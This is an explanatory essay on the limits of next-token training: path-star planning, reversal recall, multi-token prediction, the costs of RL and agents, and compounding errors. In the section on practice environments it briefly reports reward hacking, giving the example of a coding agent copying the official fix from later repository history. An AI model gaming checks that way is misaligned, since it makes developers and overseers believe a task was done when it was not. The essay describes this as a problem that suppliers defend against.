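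Frydenlund got better results by changing the data and the network. He added copies of each graph with different goals, which made it harder for the model to rely on accidental patterns. An encoder-decoder, in which positions in the prompt exchange information in both directions, then sometimes solved the fully shuffled task with ordinary teacher forcing (at best in five of eleven runs, on graphs with three arms). A larger BERT-style network, trained to fill in hidden nodes, solved it in nearly every run. Frydenlund also proved that a GPT-style network can represent a solution to the task, so such networks fail because they don't learn the solution, not because they lack the capacity.

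He blames the combination of teacher forcing and a network that conditions only on earlier tokens, and doubts that the problem extends much beyond reconstructing graphs from shuffled pieces. The evidence supports that diagnosis more than the claim that next-token training cannot teach planning.

Size and pretraining also help. *Looking beyond the next token* reports in an appendix that Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, given plain next-token training on the task, solved the graphs with two and five arms when paths were five nodes long. The 1-billion-parameter version stayed at chance on both. The larger model did no better than chance with 20 arms or with ten-node paths.

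### Which tokens predict which

In a related failure, a model may recall a fact in only one direction. If the fact appears in training only as "Paris is the capital of France", the model may learn to name the country when given the city but not the city when given the country. Researchers call this the reversal curse, and *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte et al., 2024) treats it as a case of a more general problem.

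For two tokens, the chain rule gives two equally valid factorizations:

p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) × p(x₁ | x₂)

When x₁ comes before x₂ in the text, next-token training teaches the network to predict x₂ from x₁, but the loss has no term for predicting x₁ from x₂. A network can therefore predict x₂ perfectly and still be useless at recovering x₁ from it.

Kitouni and colleagues tested recall in both directions with made-up pairs of keys and values. After next-token training, the model retrieved values from keys with 100% accuracy and keys from values with 0%. Adding copies of the text with all tokens reversed did not help, because this also reversed the tokens within each name. BERT-style training, which hides a fixed share of the tokens and trains the model to predict them, reached only about 20% in each direction. Hiding a random share of the tokens in each example, anywhere from none to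 all, taught the network to predict any part of the text from any other. This gave 100% in both directions and also solved a two-arm path-star task on which next-token training stayed at 50%. Text generators that fill in tokens in any order are based on the same idea.

The advantage was much smaller on real text. Kitouni and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters on Wikipedia passages and asked about the facts in them:

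| Training | Forward questions | Backward questions |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 14% | 4.3% |
| Random share of tokens hidden | 11% | 7.9% |

The model trained in every direction did better on backward questions but worse on forward ones. Kitouni and colleagues say it progressed slowly because predicting a distant word from a few fragments of text is much harder than predicting the next one.

### Putting the goal into the data

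Researchers can also rearrange the training text while keeping the objective and the network the same. Trelawney, the method in *Looking beyond the next token*, copies a later piece of a training example to an earlier position and puts special markers around the copy. In the two-arm example, the answer might become 12, [7, 33], 40, 7, 33, 58, where the brackets stand for the markers. Half of the training examples get such an insertion.

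The model now has to predict a node further along the path before it takes the hard first step. If that node is close to the goal, the model can find it with only one or two lookups and then use it to choose the right arm. After this training, the 1-billion-parameter Llama solved the five-node graphs with up to 20 arms, even when it wrote the path in the ordinary way, without an insertion. On ten-node paths, it stayed at chance in ordinary generation but reached 91% when it first wrote its own subgoal.

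On a second task, tracing an algorithm that finds groups of mutually reachable nodes in a graph, accuracy on the largest graphs rose from 27% to 51%. In story comparisons judged by GPT-4, the Trelawney model won 77% when it received an explicit goal and the ordinary model received example stories. Without a goal, it won only 40%, so the training may have slightly worsened the stories it writes without one.

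### Multi-token prediction

Multi-token prediction changes the loss. The network keeps a shared trunk, which processes the text as usual, but gets several output heads. At each position, the first head predicts the next token, the second head predicts the token after that, and so on up to head k. The loss at a position is the average over the heads:

−(1/k) × [ln p₁(next token) + ln p₂(second token ahead) + … + ln pₖ(k-th token ahead)]

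With k = 1, this is the ordinary next-token loss. After training, the system can discard the extra heads and generate text from the first head alone, or keep them and generate faster by drafting several tokens at once.

With four heads, the model has four targets at the position of the central node 12: 40, 7, 33 and 58. The last is the goal, which is already in the prompt; 33 is one lookup away from it, and 7 is two lookups away. The true path still appears in the input at later positions, but the model cannot yet copy it at this position, so the intermediate nodes again provide guidance.

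Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested multi-token prediction in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, generating all answers with the first head alone. On two-arm graphs with five-node paths, predicting one extra token during training raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with 500,000 training examples. More data did not improve the next-token model's accuracy.

They then replaced the star with a binary tree, which branches at every intermediate node, so the model could no longer cheat by copying along an arm. The next-token model now improved with more data and parameters, as expected if the cheat had been holding it back. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so its benefit doesn't come only from blocking the cheat.

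Huang and colleagues also tried two standard puzzles, and their results suggest that the benefit of predicting several tokens at once depends a great deal on the task. In Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, seven-token prediction raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%. In 3-SAT, where it must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5%.

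### How the backward solution emerges

To explain the improvement, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer with two layers and two heads. Each path consists of a start node, a middle node and an end node. The prompt finishes with the end node followed by the start node, and the model must output the middle node.

The second head must predict the end node, which always comes just before the last position. Layer 1 can therefore supply the answer by learning to copy the previous token into each position. Each connection appears in the prompt as two consecutive tokens, so the same rule also copies the middle node to the end node's position in the list. Layer 2 then has to find the end node in the list and read the middle node that layer 1 copied there.

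With next-token loss alone, the training signal reaches layer 1 only through layer 2, which initially gives every position equal weight. The middle node is somewhere in the list but never just before the last position. The signal therefore pushes layer 1 away from the rule it needs. The extra head avoids this because its signal reaches layer 1 directly.

The proof depends on some convenient choices. Huang and colleagues connected the second head directly to layer 1, based on what they had seen in trained networks, and they proved convergence for training one layer and then the other. The proof covers only one extra token and three-node paths. However, they found similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer on larger graphs, which is some evidence that the mechanism is more general.

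Several large models already use some form of multi-token prediction. Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Next, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. DeepSeek-V3 predicts the extra tokens in sequence instead of with independent heads. Developers also want multi-token prediction because it speeds up generation, so its adoption does not show that it improves planning in these models. Still, the developers of some leading models have stopped training on the next token alone without giving up the transformer or the text corpus.

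### What changes when the model writes out the steps

Eran Malach's *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) gives the main theoretical result in favor of next-token prediction. It shows that even very simple next-token predictors, such as linear ones, can learn any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, provided the training text includes the intermediate steps. Each step can be easy enough for a weak predictor to learn, though a hard function may then need many steps.

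Path-star doesn't contradict this, as Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, because its training examples show no steps before the first decision. If the model wrote "58, 33, 7, 40" as working and then gave the path, each token would follow from a single lookup, which is what made the reversed task easy. Writing out working before the answer, called a chain of thought, can therefore remove the failure without any change to the loss.

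The theorem assumes that the training data includes the steps, but published text often leaves them out. Textbook proofs, for example, rarely include failed attempts. Reinforcement learning can fill part of this gap by rewarding any reasoning that leads to correct answers, but the model must already produce useful reasoning some of the time. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same dependence on training data in their parity example.

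Rewarding only the answer would probably not solve path-star. The reward would show whether the model's first step was right, but supervised training on the first node alone failed despite providing at least as much information. RL would have to get the model to write down the lookups. That requires knowing which steps are useful, which Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge is easy to specify for a graph but much harder for a novel.

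### Evidence of planning inside trained models

A model can also do some planning without writing anything down, and next-token training partly encourages this. Attention passes information forward through the text, so training that reduces the loss on a later token also adjusts the computations at earlier positions. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, by Wu, Morris and Levine, uses the term "pre-caching" for computing something now because a later token will need it.

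The path-star task offers almost no reward for pre-caching, because a model can predict each later node from the one just before it. Ordinary text, by contrast, often rewards partial planning. A poet chooses the words in the middle of a line partly to reach the rhyme, so a model with even a rough guess at the rhyme will predict those words slightly better. The loss then falls gradually as the model gets better at planning.

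In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal and colleagues used a single internal state of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to predict two or three tokens ahead. This doesn't prove that transformers build multi-step plans, although Wyatt and colleagues say it does. The word "City" is easy to anticipate after "New York" without a plan, and information that helps with the current token may also happen to predict later ones.

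Anthropic's rhyme experiment is stronger evidence because it shows that the rhyming word the model had prepared influenced the line it wrote. When the researchers changed that word, the model wrote a different line to fit.

### Two experiments on learned maps

Planning also requires a reasonably accurate model of the situation. The Othello and New York experiments gave opposite impressions of whether next-token training produces one. Both used it on sequences of moves, so the objective alone cannot explain the difference.

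In the Othello study, Kenneth Li and colleagues found a representation of the board inside the network. When they edited it, the predicted moves changed to suit the edited position, so the network was using that representation to predict moves.

In the New York study, Keyon Vafa and colleagues forced the models to take detours, and models trained on efficient routes often failed to recover. Models trained on random walks through the city handled the detours much better and had more accurate maps. A likely reason is that efficient routes seldom show what happens after a wrong turn, so errors in that part of the map hardly affect the loss.

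This looks more like a problem with the data than with next-token prediction. A model trained on the same routes to fill in hidden turns in any order would have the same gaps.

### Which failures belong to the objective

The inability to recall a fact in reverse is the failure most clearly caused by the objective, because next-token loss on text that states a fact in one order never trains recall in the other. Chain of thought helps only partly. A model that cannot name the person born on a certain date could list possible names and recall each one's birthday, but only if it can generate the right name. RL has the same difficulty. The practical remedy is to train on text that states the fact in both orders, which a large corpus often contains for well-known facts but often lacks for obscure ones.

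The path-star failure depends on the training objective, the order of the output, the layout of the prompt and the network's restriction to attending only to earlier tokens. Changing any of these can help, and the successful changes are small compared with replacing language models. Adding prediction heads or rearranging the data keeps nearly all of the training method. Chain of thought keeps all of it but requires the model to generate more tokens at each use.

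None of the path-star experiments involved a frontier model, and most used networks with fewer than a billion parameters. They show that next-token training can miss a simple solution. Today's agents write out their reasoning, are trained with RL and can check the results of their actions, so the experiments do not establish that these agents fail at long tasks because next-token training missed a simple solution.

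## What does it cost to turn a text predictor into an agent?

Written reasoning, RL and checking the results of actions all help a model with tasks it does badly after pretraining alone, but they all cost money. The developer pays for expert demonstrations, practice tasks and RL runs once per model. Running the agent costs money every time somebody uses it.

No leading developer publishes the full cost of turning a text predictor into an agent. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training runs of models it released. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they went public. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never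 released. The cost of a final run, whether for pretraining or RL, therefore excludes most of the cost of finding a method that works.

### Demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations takes little compute. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a small experiment with a model that had a search tool. Training on 200 expert demonstrations took about 12 minutes, while RL took about 55 hours on one GPU.

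Demonstrations are expensive if people have to produce them. At $120 an hour, an engineer's demonstration of an eight-hour task costs $960 before anyone has checked it. Much of this money goes through companies such as Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to work on AI training. Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), citing a financial document obtained by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million. Developers of foundation models paid about 91% of that, or roughly $560 million. That sum covers grading and evaluation as well as demonstrations, and Mercor has several large competitors.

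Developers can also get demonstrations from the model itself, by keeping its successful attempts and training on them. For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers, and heard that demonstrations suit tasks where a good attempt is easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. One good attempt is enough to train on, whereas RL needs several attempts with different scores.

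### Reinforcement learning with automatic checks

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute for RL into generating attempts, updating the weights and evaluating the results. Running a program's tests takes little compute, but some tasks need a second language model to grade the attempts. A larger model also uses more compute per token, so the same compute budget allows fewer attempts and updates. For agents, generating attempts can take most of the training time, as it did in the 55-hour run, where the model made 16 attempts, with searches along the way, for each update of its weights.

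Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives an estimate for a longer task. Suppose the model makes 64 attempts, each attempt uses 500,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $15:

64 × 0.5 million tokens × $15 per million = $480

If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. The estimate may be high, because Mechanize sells practice tasks and wants to persuade developers that expensive ones are worth buying. Half a million tokens per attempt was an extrapolation, and $15 looks more like a customer's price than a developer's own cost. Still, long tasks are expensive because the cost rises in proportion to both their length and the number of attempts.

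### RL's share of training compute

RL started as a tiny addition to pretraining. In late 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that RL added only about 1% to the training compute of OpenAI's o1. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* also discusses a chart from xAI which suggests that Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) gives much lower figures for Google and for Alibaba's Qwen models. By contrast, Cursor, which makes a programming tool and trains its own agents on top of existing base models, announced in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had multiplied its RL compute by 20 and used more compute for post-training than went into pretraining the base model.

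| Model | Compute after pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | RL about 1% of pretraining | Estimate by Ord |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Post-training probably under 5% of pretraining | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Grok 4 (2025) | RL about equal to pretraining | Ord, from xAI's chart |
| Qwen models (early 2026) | Post-training about 5% of pretraining | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
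| Composer 1.5 (2026) | Post-training more than pretraining | Cursor |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | 85% of total compute, including further pretraining | Cursor |

The Composer models are a special case because they are specialised for coding, and Composer 2.5 starts from Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot had already paid to pretrain. The 85% also includes further training on code, so RL's share is unknown.

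Using a large share of compute for RL is not necessarily wasteful. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, for a fixed amount of compute, the best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Frontier models are vastly larger, so the trend may not continue.

In Denain and Wu's estimates, a FLOP of RL also costs more than a FLOP of pretraining, because during RL the model spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does.

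### Practice environments

Training an agent requires an environment for it to act in, such as a copy of a shopping site, a spreadsheet program or a code repository. The environment includes the tools the agent may use. A task adds an instruction and a grader that checks whether the agent succeeded.

Kourabi and Patel report that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. At that price, 300 copies would cost $6 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees cited a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Individual tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000, and exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

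Coding tasks are cheaper because developers can produce them automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project that started with 450,000 proposed changes to software on GitHub. A program kept those that came with usable tests, then checked that at least one test failed before the change and that every test that had failed passed after it. That left 21,336 tasks, or about 5%. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At $200 to $2,000 each, that many tasks would have cost $5 million to $49 million. Running each task once at Mechanize's figure of $480 would cost about $12 million.

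Estimates of total spending differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a report in The Information that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the year from September 2025. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's annual spending with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments at only tens of millions of dollars. The first figure was a plan and the second is an investor's estimate for part of the market, so neither gives a reliable total. Even $1 billion would be small beside OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026, which Barber and Denain put at $19 billion. Still, suppliers have shifted quickly toward RL. Scale AI, one of the largest, now works mostly on RL, according to Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026).

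Good training tasks are harder to buy than large numbers of tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the task. For example, a coding agent might copy the official fix from the repository's later history. Suppliers have to test their graders repeatedly against such tricks. Tasks also need the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

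### How much a pass or fail can teach

Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that training on long attempts is especially inefficient when each attempt gives only one result at the end.

In pretraining, 10,000 tokens of text give the model 10,000 targets. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so the model can learn at most that much from each target. A partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that it gets about 3 bits of new information per token for most of pretraining, or about 30,000 bits from the whole text. If an agent generates 10,000 tokens and then learns only whether it passed or failed, it gets at most one bit.

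That is a ratio of 30,000 to 1. For an attempt of a million tokens, which Ord considers realistic for tasks that take a person an hour or two, the ratio would be about 3 million to 1. The ratio is lower for shorter attempts, and he puts the overall reduction at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

The model gets a full bit only if it succeeds half the time. In general, with success rate p, the result carries

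−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

At a success rate of 2%, near the minimum that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, a pass-or-fail result provides an average of only 0.14 bits of information. The tasks that would extend a model's abilities most are also those with the least informative results.

These figures are upper limits on what the model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Some information is also more useful than other information. Learning whether a program works helps a coding agent more than learning the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. A pretrained model may also need only a few bits, since ten are enough to pick one of 1,024 strategies it can already carry out.

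Developers can try to help a model learn more from each attempt. A grader can give partial credit, and Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with written feedback on particular mistakes as well as a final score. Such methods can take extra computing. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) compared ten alternatives with GRPO, the standard method, which scores each attempt against others at the same task. Nine took longer to train than GRPO, and the tenth took about the same time.

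Ord suspects that the shortage of information makes what models learn from RL narrower. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised their developers. RL mostly improves the skills that developers choose to train. He notes that training DeepMind's early game-playing agents on one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another. GPT-6 Astra's high score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against a strong version of this view, but outsiders don't know how closely the model's training tasks resembled those games.

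### What more RL compute buys

Ord's other argument uses two charts that OpenAI published when it introduced o1, showing the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Increasing inference compute by a factor of 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

Both charts use a logarithmic scale for compute, and Ord reads the RL line as half as steep as the inference line. On that reading, it takes 10,000 times more RL compute to match the improvement from 100 times more inference compute. The result is sensitive to the slope. With the rounded scores above, RL gains 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a rise of 60 points takes about 4,300 times more compute. A later OpenAI chart fits the 10,000 figure better, since the score there rose from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more RL compute.

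Ord's rule is that multiplying RL compute by r has about the same effect as multiplying inference compute by √r. The 20-fold increase in RL compute for Composer 1.5 would then have about the same effect as using 4.5 times as much inference compute.

That can still be worthwhile, because the developer pays for RL once but for inference at every use. Suppose a tenfold increase in RL raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pretraining, as Ord thinks may have happened between o1 and o3. If the new model needs a third as many tokens to reach the same score, the savings on inference soon exceed the cost of the extra training. This advantage disappears once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, because another tenfold increase in RL then multiplies total training compute by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute.

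Ord also compares RL with the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier estimates equate that with about 1,000 times more inference compute. By his rule, getting the same gain from RL would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute, which no company could afford once RL is a large part of the budget. In October 2025 he expected at most one more cheap jump in reasoning ability. A month later, in the paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for "another jump or two".

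### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs. It disputes the 10,000 figure and the idea that high inference costs will last.

The figure comes from a few points on charts for one company's early reasoning models, and Epoch AI complains that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes. Ord partly addresses this with a labelled version of the o1 chart, which confirms that each axis covers a factor of 100. But data is still scarce, and methods have changed. Epoch AI cites a newer RL method whose scores rose more than twice as steeply with compute as GRPO's did. If OpenAI's slope doubled too, 100 times more RL compute would raise scores as much as 100 times more inference compute, and the gap Ord found would disappear. The newer method's results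 come from much smaller runs, so they don't show what happens at the frontier.

Epoch AI has better evidence that the price of a given ability falls quickly. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months, which is equivalent to falling by a factor of about 5 a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that prices generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a $50,000 job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

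Part of the price decline comes from small models trained to imitate large ones. Epoch AI concedes that these tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so some of the saving may be illusory. The price of last year's ability can also fall while the price of the newest ability rises, and a company that always wants the best agent pays the newest price. Ord's claim that RL gives poor returns is plausible for the models he studied but too uncertain to use as a forecast. He later wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he expected developers to return to a mixture of pretraining, RL and inference scaling.

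### The harness and the context

The harness needs its own computers. Cursor, quoted by Willison, says it had to run hundreds of thousands of isolated coding environments at once to train Composer with RL. A deployed agent needs fewer environments, but the harness also determines how much text the model has to process.

The weights don't change during use, so a simple harness supplies the whole history at every turn. Suppose an agent works for 200 turns and each turn adds 2,000 tokens of instructions, reasoning and tool results. The model reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 400,000 on the last:

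2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 2,000 × 20,100 = 40.2 million tokens

Only 0.4 million of these tokens are distinct. The other 39.8 million are repeats.

The KV cache avoids most of the repeated work, because the system only has to process the latest 2,000 tokens at each turn. Customers pay a lower price for cached tokens. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists Composer 2.5 at $0.50 per million new input tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones, which gives these costs for the example:

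| Text read | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 0.4 million | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Repeated reading | 39.8 million | $19.90 | $7.96 |
| Total | 40.2 million | $20.10 | $8.16 |

Caching reduces the bill by 59%, even though 99% of the input tokens are repeats. Even with a 90% discount on cached tokens, the repeats would cost $1.99, ten times as much as the new input. If the model wrote a quarter of the distinct tokens, the output would add only about $0.25 at $2.50 per million.

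The cost also grows faster than the number of turns. In a 400-turn run, the model processes 160.4 million input tokens. The run costs $32.32 with caching, about four times as much as a 200-turn run.

Part of this reflects real work, because caching doesn't remove the comparisons between each new token and the earlier ones. Over the 400,000 tokens, every attention layer makes about 80 billion comparisons, compared with about 5.4 trillion without caching. The cache also takes up more memory as it grows, and it doesn't enlarge the context window. If the harness changes an early part of the text, the system has to recompute everything after the change.

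A harness can shorten the history instead. If it replaced the old text with a 2,000-token summary after every 50 turns, the model would read about 10.5 million tokens instead of 40.2 million, but the summary might omit a detail that matters later. Networks with a fixed-size memory avoid the growth differently, with a similar risk of losing details.

When a task has predictable steps, a model may not need the full conversation, and a developer can save a lot of money by using a fixed sequence of prompts instead of a free-running agent. *LLMZero* (2026) compared the two approaches in using language models to search for good RL training settings. The agent had to keep the whole conversation in its context, and its fees were 73 times as high as those for the fixed sequence. The two designs differed in other ways too, so context explains only part of the gap.

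### What an hour of an agent's work costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord also estimated what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. He used a chart from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that shows how performance on software tasks rises with spending. He divided the cost of an attempt by the time a person would need for a task that the agent completes half the time at that level of spending.

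At its cheapest, each agent cost less than the $120 an hour that METR's chart implies for a human engineer. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 cost about $0.40 an hour, and o3 about $40. Costs rose steeply as the agents approached the longest tasks they could manage. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour, and o3 reached about $350 an hour at its limit of 1.5 hours. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks.

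An attempt by o3 at that limit therefore cost about $525, compared with $180 for a person, and half of its attempts failed. If detecting failures were free, retrying until o3 succeeded would bring the average cost of a success to $1,050, so the price of an agent depends heavily on its success rate on long tasks.

The OpenAI figures may be several times too high, because METR had to estimate some of the prices. Ord saw signs that hourly costs were rising as agents took on longer tasks, but in the discussion thread he called this "weak evidence of a noisy trend". These are all 2025 figures. If Epoch AI's trend held, then a year later the o3 performance that cost $350 an hour would cost $35 to $70 an hour.

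There seems to be no comparable hourly series for the 2026 models, but newer comparisons show that cost depends heavily on the choice of agent. Cursor reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third among coding agents and found that it cost about 10 to 60 times less than the higher-effort versions of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ranked above it. Cursor chose a result that flatters its own model, but a gap that large between agents of similar rank means that no single figure can represent the price of an AI agent.

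### Which costs come from starting with text?

Some of these costs come from starting with a text predictor. The developer has to pay to train the base model to follow instructions, call tools in the right format and keep working towards a goal. The agent works through problems by writing tokens, and rereads them to use its earlier work. Another kind of agent would also need computation and memory, but it might not have to put every intermediate step into words or keep a growing transcript. The rereading is partly due to the transformer, so a different network could reduce it while still using text. An agent that kept learning after deployment might also avoid studying the same project again in each session.

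Practice environments and tools are different, because any agent that works with real software needs them. Building a copy of Slack costs the same whether the agent was first trained on text, on video or not at all, and the grader has to be hard to cheat in each case.

*Agentick* (2026) gives a small-scale comparison of RL agents without a language model and three small commercial language models on the same 37 simulated tasks. The RL agents learned each task separately, which took about 4 GPU-hours per task, or about 150 in all. The language models needed no task-specific training, and testing them cost $45 to $180 each in fees. Both approaches needed the simulated tasks and testing.

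The cost of testing depends mainly on how many attempts it takes to measure reliability. In the experiment with the search tool, the researchers ran 32,000 attempts per model for each category of problem. Safety tests add to the cost, and Ord expects the compute that developers can usefully devote to these tests to grow faster than the developers' staff. Developers would also need isolated environments, monitoring and limits on access for a capable agent of any design.

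Pass-or-fail rewards would also give little information to an agent that started without pretraining. It would get the same single result per attempt and succeed much less often. At a success rate of one in a million, an attempt carries about 0.00002 bits, and nearly every group of 64 attempts would contain only failures. Pretraining makes RL practical by raising the success rate before RL begins. Ord's information argument is therefore a reason to keep some cheap and plentiful source of training data, whether text or something else.

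A rival approach could save much more money by using less compute than by doing without human demonstrations. Eliminating demonstrations might save the industry billions of dollars a year, if Mercor's revenue is any guide, but OpenAI alone expects to spend far more than that on research compute. A rival could reduce compute by reaching the same success rate with fewer attempts in training or fewer tokens in use.

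## Do errors compound over long tasks?

Yann LeCun argues that autoregressive models cannot become reliable on long outputs, because small errors compound. An agent that fails less often on long tasks needs fewer attempts, which saves money in training and in use.

His argument, in a thread that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, takes one line of algebra. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers for good. If this probability is the same for every token and independent of what came before, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

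(1 − e)ⁿ

At an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer is right about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and a 1,000-token answer is right about once in 23,000 attempts. A 50% chance of getting 1,000 steps right requires 99.93% accuracy at each step. LeCun accepts that training can reduce the error rate, but he thinks only a model that isn't autoregressive can remove the problem. He proposes JEPA as the better path in his slides for a seminar at New York University, which PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* describes.

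Under the same formula, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step lengthens the task that a model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693, even though the gain looks small on a benchmark of short questions.

### Independence and recovery

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems meet its assumptions. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

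If errors are not independent, long tasks can go better or worse than the formula predicts. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs at 2% of steps on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of the 37% the formula predicts. But if each error makes the next one more likely, the model does worse on long tasks than its early steps suggest.

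Recovery matters even more. Suppose an agent goes wrong with probability e at each step, and once it is off course, it gets back on course with probability r at each step. Over a long task, the chance that it is on course at any given moment settles at

r / (e + r)

If an agent has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and a 20% chance of recovering at each step after that, its chance of being on track at the end is about 95%, whether the task takes 100 steps or 100,000. If it can never recover, the chance falls towards zero as the task gets longer, as LeCun says. So his argument depends on whether agents notice their mistakes and can still undo them.

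An error rate per token is also hard to interpret. If a model reasons for 10,000 tokens and gets half of its answers right, the formula puts e at about 0.007%. But most tokens involve no real decision, and in the path-star task all the difficulty was in a single token. Experiments on long tasks therefore usually measure length in steps or in the time a person would need.

### Keeping a running total

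In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add that word's number to a running total.

The researchers first tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters that answered without written reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

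The error rate also rose from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers. When all of these were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, which they attribute to the longer context. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations of text will follow a series of mistakes with another. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were largely unaffected by the longer context, but their own earlier errors still made them less accurate.

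Errors are therefore not independent here, and the dependence makes things worse. But Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may have trained them to aim for success instead of a likely continuation. It is also possible that they approached each turn afresh because the system removed their reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting the history also helped non-reasoning models, which supports the second explanation. Asking non-reasoning models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

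Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Even very large models handled no more than six without written reasoning. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. At a constant error rate, GPT-5's result would require about 99.99% accuracy per addition. However, the model can add numbers in groups, so the task isn't strictly sequential. Accuracy at addition also may not carry over to tasks with many possible actions.

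*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) uses 10,664 attempts to compare models of how success declines as tasks get longer. In 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task, a constant chance of failure at each step fitted best. In the others, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped sharply. LeCun's formula therefore often describes the decline well, but the rate of decline depended almost as much on the structure of the task as on the AI model.

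### A million steps without an error

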